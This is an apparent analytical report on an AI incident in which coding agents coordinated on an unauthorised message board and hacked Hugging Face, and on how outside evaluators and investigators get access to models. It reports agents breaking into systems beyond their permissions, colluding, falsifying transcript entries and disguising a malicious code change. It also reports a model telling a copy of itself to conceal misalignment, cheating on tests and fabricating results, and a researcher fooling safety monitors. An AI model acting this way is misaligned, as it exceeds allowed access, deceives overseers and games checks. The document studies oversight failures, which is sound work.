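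OpenAI learned some of what it now knows only after the incident, so nobody could have passed it on in early July. Researchers went back over the training records and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the model's training runs. They also checked a claim by the creators of ExploitGym, the hacking test, that some tasks might be impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This looks like one of Sambasivan's data cascades, with a defect in the test contributing to a break-in at another company. OpenAI does not say whether the staff who ran the test knew about the possible defect.

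Existing protections also failed to carry over from one part of the company to another. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the chain of thought of most of its internal coding agents and of models in many training runs, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this behaviour.

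#### Warnings that did arrive

Better communication would not have solved everything, because the responders on 27 June had found the message board and still let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) usefully distinguishes between missing warning signs and failing to act on them, and its summary says OpenAI did both.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, 2026) describes another warning, which two employees emailed to senior executives months before the incident. They were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new protections followed. The reporters saw the messages, but the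 account of what happened afterwards comes from unnamed staff. The warning was about monitoring in general, and nothing in the article suggests that the emails mentioned the message board. Still, they reached people with the authority to act, so a better reporting channel would have made no difference.

#### Why nobody passed it on

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say why the staff who knew about the board did not tell the security leaders. When WIRED asked, a spokesperson repeated that, with the benefit of hindsight, the company could have responded earlier. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the technical report for including no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. METR and Redwood Research could not fill the gap either. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents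 hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and every earlier warning fell outside those dates.

The technical report suggests some explanations, though these are inferences. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a constant problem and says it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has seen. A team that often sees agents look for shortcuts could easily have taken the message board for another shortcut. OpenAI also says this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A researcher might see a training problem where a security engineer sees a network intrusion, and each might handle it competently within their own team without thinking that the other needed to know.

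OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in its post than in its technical report. It writes in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post that they "should have". It does not specify which signals it means, but it mentions the May observation in the same sentence of the post. "Should have" is more candid because it implies that somebody already had enough information to act.

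### How OpenAI is centralising its incident response

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It is now adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The procedure will set severity levels and define which behaviours staff must escalate at each level, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It will cover problems that employees notice as well as those that automated monitors detect, so it should apply to an observation like the one in May. It will also specify which teams have to take part, and who can pause the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI's technical report records that testing resumed on 7 July but not who approved the restart.

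The most serious alerts from OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors now page staff at any hour. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June the on-call staff let a test continue although the suspicious activity was real. A rule like this would have pushed them to stop it, but that alert came from a cybersecurity tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule only for the chain-of-thought monitors.

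Stopping a model also requires knowing where it is running. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of models behind the break-in was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. The company is building tools to find and halt tests across the organisation.

Many of these measures were still plans when OpenAI announced them, and WIRED found it unclear how the company would carry out several of them. They also depend on staff being willing to raise an alarm. Whether staff would do so became a more pressing question in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covers the dispute.

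### When a safety team changes hands

A reorganisation transfers many duties at once, often just as the people who understand them are leaving. OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams repeatedly since 2024.

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than they are, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Within days, OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the members into its wider research. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the scientific leadership of alignment work but left for Anthropic that August, after about three months in the role. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. These complaints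 are about priorities and do not show that the company lost any particular knowledge.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The team ended in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage wrote in a public farewell note that the economic researchers would join the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other staff would move to various teams. Brundage was also arranging to transfer some projects to a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. This was unusually informative for a public departure, because outsiders could see who was supposed to receive at least part of the work. They could not see which questions were still open, or whether the recipients had accepted them.

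OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm, has changed leaders repeatedly. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and had left the role by April 2025, when the company said its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, governed the work. OpenAI hired another head of Preparedness in early 2026.

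That July, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff of plans to leave, and Saachi Jain became the interim replacement. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called it the latest in a long line of safety departures and team closures.

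In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in separate teams had each taken on an area such as biological or cyber risk, according to Engadget's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, according to an 18 August update to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Both sides could be describing the same arrangement, with a smaller central team and specialists elsewhere, but neither has published enough detail to tell. The Preparedness Framework, which sets the rules the team works under, has survived. OpenAI's technical report later that month still described the Safety Advisory Group as overseeing it.

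#### The case for spreading safety work around

OpenAI has a serious argument for moving safety staff closer to the people who build models. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in July that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A separate safety team may hear about a model only when it is nearly finished and expensive to change. People who work alongside the developers can see problems during training, when the agents' message board first appeared. Deng and colleagues found some support for this at other companies, where responsible-AI work lasted longer when it was part of ordinary development.

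But the same review recommends named owners, dedicated staff and a clear route for raising concerns, because work that belongs to everybody is easy to drop under pressure. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, staff close to the training saw the problem, but their observation did not reach the people who later had to judge whether testing was safe. OpenAI's plans now combine both ideas, with safety specialists inside research and a central procedure for incidents. That seems sensible, provided the specialists still have time for safety as a launch approaches.

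No public evidence shows that any of these reorganisations caused OpenAI to lose a specific finding or leave a known hazard unattended. It is reasonable to suspect that they did some damage, since experienced people take unwritten knowledge with them, and the Mars orbiter's navigators suffered from that kind of loss. The timing of the July changes is suggestive, because Stan's article appeared on 11 July, the day agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. But the observation in May and the decision in June to let the test continue both came before those changes, and OpenAI does not mention the reorganisation as a cause in its account of the incident.

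## What does an outside evaluator receive, and what must it take on trust?

Staff at OpenAI could have asked another team about the agents' message board, but an outside evaluator can question only the people a developer makes available and test only the model it has access to. Any evaluation therefore relies partly on the evaluator's own measurements and partly on what the developer said. The two are easier to tell apart in METR's evaluations of three OpenAI models between August 2025 and June 2026, because METR published a summary of what OpenAI had told it.

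### What goes wrong when something is missing

An evaluator first needs to know which checkpoint it is testing. Otherwise it can't compare its results with anyone else's, and readers will assume the results apply to the model on sale. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer may have a reason to be vague about the version. The one that does best in a safety test may not be the one customers like best, so the developer could benefit from submitting one and selling the other. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works.

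Evaluators also need the model both with and without its safeguards. They may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability if they test only the protected version, or overstate what the public could do with the product if they test only the unprotected one. Knowing how the safeguards work also helps. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

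Without the chain of thought, an evaluator may underestimate a model that fails on purpose or overestimate one that passes by cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits automated review of GPT-5's reasoning with making deliberate underperformance seem unlikely and uncovering many cases of cheating.

Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, METR estimated about 2 hours 42 minutes using its own agent software, which lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. With OpenAI's Codex software, the estimate was under an hour. METR could not run the two on identical tasks, but the gap is large and suggests that a developer's own tools are not always the best for a particular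 test. An evaluator needs the developer's advice and enough time to try alternatives.

The evaluator can compare its own results with the developer's internal test results. If the developer got a much higher score on a similar test, the evaluator has probably set something up wrongly, and without the comparison it might publish the low score as a fact about the model. Information about training data helps the evaluator judge whether the model may have seen something similar to its answer in training. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. This looks like impressive reasoning unless one knows that people post TikZ drawings of animals online, which could easily have ended up in the training data.

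An evaluator that doesn't know about past incidents may conclude that a model doesn't misbehave in some way when the tests never prompted it to. Before METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of summer 2026, OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company. METR reports that in some of them the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR had focused its testing on what the model could do, so it would have had little chance of discovering such behaviour on its own.

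Finally, evaluators need time to use what they receive. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build suitable software or repeat a failed run, so they mostly find the obvious problems. A week may be enough to discover that a model is dangerous, but finding no danger in that time is weak evidence that the model is safe. Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

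### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026 to make the term concrete.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators have black-box access: they can put questions to the model and read its output but can't look inside. They can test several checkpoints, use a version without refusal training, read the chain of thought and switch filters on and off. The developer tells them which topics it left out of the training data, gives them the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request), describes the safeguards and makes basic statements about its tests. The evaluators get at least 20 business days.

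AL2 adds grey-box access. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it selects its words, and see the probability it gave to each piece of text. Those probabilities let them estimate performance accurately from fewer runs. The developer also explains its internal test methods in detail. AL3 gives evaluators white-box access, which lets them examine and alter the calculations inside the model. They also receive a detailed breakdown of the training data and the full reports and transcripts of internal tests, and have more than 20 business days to use them.

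The Code recognises three standards that might count as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They think AL1 might be enough for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a bigger jump or a release that depends on the evaluation's result. This is their reading of the Code, which they admit leaves room for disagreement, and they worked from public information about what companies provide.

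The "best practice" standard of 20 business days is demanding. Outsiders had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. No outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a proprietary model, so the evidence that AL3 finds more comes from models whose files anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach, but they warn that one kind of access can't always replace another. For example, a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, is very hard to detect from outside even with the whole training dataset.

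The levels were meant to give everyone a common vocabulary, but their definitions already differ. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopted the levels in May for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. An evaluator offered "AL1 access" should therefore ask what it includes.

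### The version tested and the version released

METR's log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how hard it can be to evaluate a model while the developer is still finishing it. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR to treat the second as final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and distorted the results, and said METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

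The published results date from after the warning, except where METR says that they concern the early checkpoint, which OpenAI had replaced. METR gave the model two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and three of the five attempts at each used the early checkpoint. Using the older version made little difference, because all ten attempts failed. The bug could have mattered more if OpenAI had noticed it two weeks later, because METR would already have published and its readers would have had no reason to suspect the figures.

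The log contains no evidence that OpenAI released a different model from the last one METR tested. But METR relied on OpenAI's word that it had the final checkpoint. Bucknall and colleagues think cryptography might eventually let a developer prove that the tested and released models match.

Longer evaluations would make this problem worse unless developers finish their models earlier. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model can change a good deal in 20 business days. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between plenty of time with an early version and a few days with the final one.

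### The statements behind METR's conclusions

METR began using what it called an assurance checklist in August 2025, when it asked OpenAI a set of questions about GPT-5. METR says the answers made it more confident that its measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. METR's published report left out some of what OpenAI said. Lucas Sato wrote on the forum LessWrong that the redactions included further details and specific language from the checklist, but that none of them affected the conclusions.

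Three months later METR sent OpenAI a checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and got answers to the most critical parts within five days. This time it published a table that sets each of its assumptions beside a summary of OpenAI's answer. The evaluation was meant to judge whether OpenAI's next six months of development might produce AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, or that can acquire resources, keep itself running and evade shutdown. METR concluded that both were unlikely. It needed to assume five things:

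| What METR assumed | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not given the model a reason to hide information or otherwise mislead the evaluators | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and training had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not far better than existing ones at sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) or tampering with evidence | The measured abilities fitted the trend expected from greater computing power in training, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
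| METR's results agreed with the evidence OpenAI had | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of any security-critical task |
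| METR's upper limit for the next six months, a time horizon of 20 hours, was reasonable | OpenAI had shared confidential information that bore on this |

METR states under the table that it has not independently verified these answers and assumes they are true. It could partly test some of them, for instance by trying other agent software. It had no way to check what OpenAI used the model for internally, and readers can't see the company's answer in the last row. In the second row, METR's summary of the answer about monitoring refers to GPT-5's reasoning, not the newer model's. That may be a harmless leftover from August, but the Ariane 5 inquiry shows why it is worth checking whether a statement about the old version still holds for the new one.

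Several answers also depend on what OpenAI "knew". An employee can truthfully say that there is no known contrary evidence while a colleague elsewhere in the company has some, so an attestation can be no more reliable than the search someone made before signing it. In the Hugging Face case, what one team had seen did not reach the leaders of the July response.

#### If OpenAI had kept back a better technique

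METR's forecast started from an estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR calculated how quickly the time horizon of OpenAI's models had been growing, allowed for the company having had a similar model internally 60 days earlier, and ran the projection many times with different plausible values. It then took a figure near the top of the resulting range, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. This was below 20 hours, which METR still considered too low for either danger.

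If the third row was wrong, and OpenAI had a technique that made the model much better at long tasks, METR's forecast would be too low. With growth at the same rate, the forecast rises in proportion to its starting point, so a technique that multiplied the time horizon by about one and a half would take the forecast past 20 hours. METR would then lose its stated margin, though this alone would not show that the model was dangerous. METR's own scoring choices could change the estimate by more than that. When it counted cheating as success and removed seven faulty tasks, the time horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes, which it still called far from concerning. The conclusion could hold despite a moderate error in this row, but probably not if a technique made the model five or ten times better.

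#### If training had taught the model to hide its reasoning

The first row matters because METR used the model's reasoning to look for sandbagging. It examined 81 transcripts, some by hand and the rest with an automated monitor. The monitor flagged seven, which staff checked and judged to be false alarms. In an earlier trial, the same kind of monitor caught 79% of artificial examples.

A search like this is informative only if a model that was holding back would tend to show it in its reasoning. If training had penalised suspicious thoughts, an honest model and a dishonest one that had learned not to write such thoughts down would both probably produce clean transcripts, so the 81 transcripts would barely help to distinguish them.

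METR's other reasons for doubting that the model was sandbagging were that the results fitted the trend and that a model so unreliable on long tasks would struggle to carry out a sophisticated deception. But METR relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores and expectations to establish the trend. The conclusion depends mostly on OpenAI having understood its own model and described it accurately, even though the five separate rows can look like independent evidence.

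In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought while training several released GPT-5 models, against its own policy, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community site Skool. The company said it had found no clear evidence of harm. A developer could therefore give an assurance like OpenAI's earlier one about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in good faith and discover months later that it was mistaken, though the disclosure doesn't show that the earlier statement was false.

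### GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, METR was receiving more material. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to help outside assessors set up the Codex software. OpenAI also updated its answers to key claims from the questionnaire METR had developed for its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR still could not produce a reliable measurement.

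The trouble was that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

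METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a range from 5 to 40. Scoring it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. None of these methods is obviously right. Scoring cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved a task honestly just because it didn't. Scoring it as success credits the model for work it avoided. Excluding the attempts avoids both assumptions but discards all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which were already few. After METR (2026) enlarged the task set that January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or longer.

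METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. In November, METR had relied on OpenAI's statements to support a number it had measured itself for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied on OpenAI's scores, along with the trend, in place of a robust measurement.

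METR's conclusion was also narrower than OpenAI's. METR did not believe that the model reached "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two danger thresholds for AI that can improve AI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below "High", the lower threshold. METR's judgment is consistent with that rating but does not confirm it. OpenAI and METR agreed about the cheating. R&D World quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement, in the system card, that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

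#### What METR made of the incidents

The model's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, and OpenAI had detected and reported them. METR took this as a reassuring sign that the company would also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. It praised OpenAI for extensively monitoring its internal use of the model, sharing information about incidents, and not training against the chain of thought.

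This argument is reasonable, but it is hard to test. METR says that it might worry more if later models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Almost any result could therefore seem alarming unless someone can look at how the developer trains and monitors its models. METR accepts this, and says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle the matter because doing so would take deep access to internal systems.

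METR published these remarks on 26 June, about a month after an OpenAI team first saw agents using the message board. The remarks do not mention the board or identify the May events among the incidents OpenAI had shared. The public record therefore does not show whether METR had been told about them.

METR had already had some of this deeper access during its embedded exercise at Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, which suggests that an AI model would find them much harder to defeat while it has to reason in writing. The exercise let METR test a safeguard that it would otherwise have had to accept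 on the company's description. Other parts of the same risk assessment still depended on attestations, including statements from the four participating companies that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR now proposes to examine both a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may hide evidence of worse ones.

### Evaluators have secrets too

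Evaluators also have information to protect. If a developer sees the test questions, the questions may end up in the training data of its next model, and a high score will then mean very little. A developer that knows only the scoring method can still tune a model to score well without making it safer. Some tests also contain dangerous information, such as details of cyberattacks.

Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information the evaluator requires from the owner. If the two overlap (*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. There is another if the evaluator's private information overlaps with what the owner requires (*P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual when both overlaps exist, and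 solving one party's privacy problem does not solve the other's.

The usual arrangement protects the developer much better than the evaluator. The model stays on the developer's computers and the evaluator sends its questions there, so the developer could record every one. Because of this risk, ARC-AGI's creators ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions from their reasoning test and withheld a fully private set. Some developers promise zero data retention, meaning they won't store what passes through their systems, but an outsider may be unable to confirm that they keep this promise.

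According to METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the connections that let its evaluators see the model's reasoning did not come with zero data retention, so they had to give up that protection for the tests they ran.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and ran their pollution controls properly only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need a way to detect tests, since it generally knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

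However, the developer may have good reason to watch, such as checking that evaluators stay within the agreed limits and don't leak what they learn. It can also help them. After METR's early work on Claude, Anthropic said that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that secrecy can deprive evaluators of this help, but think independence may well justify that. They also consider the objection that secret tests are hard for anyone to scrutinise, and suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for the evaluators.

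None of the technical solutions was ready when the paper was written. A neutral intermediary could see the developer's and the evaluator's secrets and tell each only what it needs to know, but developers would have to give up some control. Secure hardware could run a private test on a private model, but the existing demonstration handled only simple benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. The paper reports no known work on proving cryptographically that a developer isn't logging an evaluator's questions.

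### Why developers limit access

Developers' fears about security have some basis. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators and elsewhere, list seven risks of outside access. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or learn to defeat its safeguards. Evaluators could also expose information by accident, have their login details stolen, or keep their access after the work ends. Google funded the project, and the report presents these risks partly as possibilities, since not all of them have occurred in public. But at least one is well established. Researchers have used the word probabilities a model returns to work out details of its internal structure, so even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally carry know-how between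 them, and that supervising outsiders takes up staff time.

A British government paper from September 2025, quoted by Hurel and colleagues, found that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need". Charnock and colleagues describe inconsistent access, information that evaluators often cannot verify, and deadlines of days instead of weeks. Bucknall and colleagues observe that evaluators can do little about this while the arrangements are voluntary, because a developer that dislikes their terms can walk away, but also warn that badly drafted regulation could give evaluators more power than developers and put the models at risk.

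The security argument for limiting access is strongest when evaluators want to look inside a model, and weakest for several things they most often lack, such as version numbers and testing time. Sharing an arbitrary version number reveals nothing sensitive. A third week of testing through the same connection adds some exposure, but probably much less than a new kind of access would. Short deadlines are more likely to result from launch dates and staff time, which are commercial decisions a company could make differently.

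Evaluators can also reduce the risk of leaks themselves. METR limits who knows about an unreleased model and trains its staff not to deny having access to one, even when they don't have it, because repeated denials would eventually reveal which model they do have. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses.

Written rules cover only part of what developers share with evaluators, who also learn a great deal by talking to a developer's staff. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to expand access for outside evaluators. Within weeks the company had dismissed three safety employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the reason OpenAI gave in the exit call was too much talking to outside safety organisations,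 and denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluation. But if its remaining staff can't tell which conversations could get them dismissed, evaluators may get the promised access to models and find fewer people willing to explain them.

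## What happens when outsiders investigate an AI incident?

Incident investigators depend on a developer's staff even more than evaluators do, because often only the staff can explain the records. In the most detailed example, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, started work at its offices that evening and published their report four weeks later. METR estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

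### The terms

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing? What instructions did the agents have? What did they do, and in what order? How did they reason? Did they try to conceal their actions? Did they work together? Did the hacking test contribute to their behaviour? The first six resemble questions METR had published the day before in a proposal for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

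The investigators agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. This is longer than the week that Fortune reported, and it formally includes the security alert of 27 June. But nearly all the transcripts that the investigators read came from 7 July or later, and the terms barred them from judging how OpenAI had handled the alert. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator-level control of the shared software service that day, and 13 July because it saw no significant attack on Hugging Face after that. These limits are sensible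 for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but they leave out the first message board, in May, and the agents' deeper intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed requests from other agents. The investigators could not pursue this because their investigation left out training. On the day their report appeared, OpenAI published a similar explanation, that the unauthorised communication probably grew out of training agents to work in groups. OpenAI may well be right, and its technical report says it hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But METR and Redwood had no chance to test the explanation, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

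The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI used its right to redact other material. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' chain of thought, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. To help readers judge the effect, they stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

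### How later evidence changed the report

The original plan was for two days on site. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. The full copy, with about 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not reach confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data or how much was missing.

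On 3 August the team sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets, but offered to go ahead without them if the report could state the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without them, saying it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct everything, and invited the team back on 5 and 6 August to ask questions about the existing data.

To measure what was missing, the team took 100 random messages from the board during that visit and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen, then repeated the test on a much larger sample and estimated that the 285 or so transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which would tend to find agents that were breaking in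 and miss others that were planning or helping.

OpenAI then collected a much more complete set of transcripts and invited the team back for 15 and 16 August. It found these 1,196 transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board during the attack. Together with the earlier set, and allowing for overlap, the investigators now had about 1,300. They repeated the tracing test on 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable or certain author of another six. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

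The new material changed the investigators' understanding of what the agents had been doing. A name that kept appearing on the board, which they had assumed referred to a project phase, was the name of an agent, usually one that had been organising the work of hundreds of others. After the second visit they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, but after the third they could describe several large joint projects and say who had assigned the work. They also learned that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, although every case they found was a small and obvious test.

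Cotra told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Indian Express, that "our view of the incident changed in big ways" over the six days. If the work had stopped after two days, as planned, the published account would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity, and nobody outside OpenAI would have had a measurement showing this.

#### What the investigators could not check

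The team could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented the team from running the model again to see whether it would behave the same way. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data, which required knowing what data might exist.

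OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. Their tracing test gave them independent evidence that few transcripts were missing, which is more than most evaluators get. But the test compared one set of OpenAI's records with another and could not detect messages that agents had exchanged elsewhere. For these, the investigators relied on their own searches of the transcripts and on OpenAI's estimate that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the shared software service. METR found that estimate plausible but did not examine it carefully.

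The date limit also weakened some of the evidence from the permitted period. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of its systems to edit or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had done so, but could not check because the transcripts from those last days were out of scope.

### AI agents as investigators

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators could not have read them in six days. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but admit that they often had to defer to the agents.

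One of the investigators' three worries about this was error. An agent preparing a chart left out a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators missed such errors for some time and expect that others remain. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

Another worry was that the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the agent that wrote this up did not make the deception clear. The investigators had a second agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents on the board had approved it. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous". Mother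 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" and complained on X that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

Finally, the analysis agents might have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators caught no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

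These doubts matter more for claims that something hardly ever happened, because those are much harder to check. If an analysis agent claims that a certain action produced a particular message, a person can look it up. The report concludes that the attacking agents only rarely reasoned about deceiving people, which is reassuring if true and fits what OpenAI's researchers told the team. But an analysis agent that reads charitably may have missed exceptions, and the investigators say they cannot rule out a few much clearer cases.

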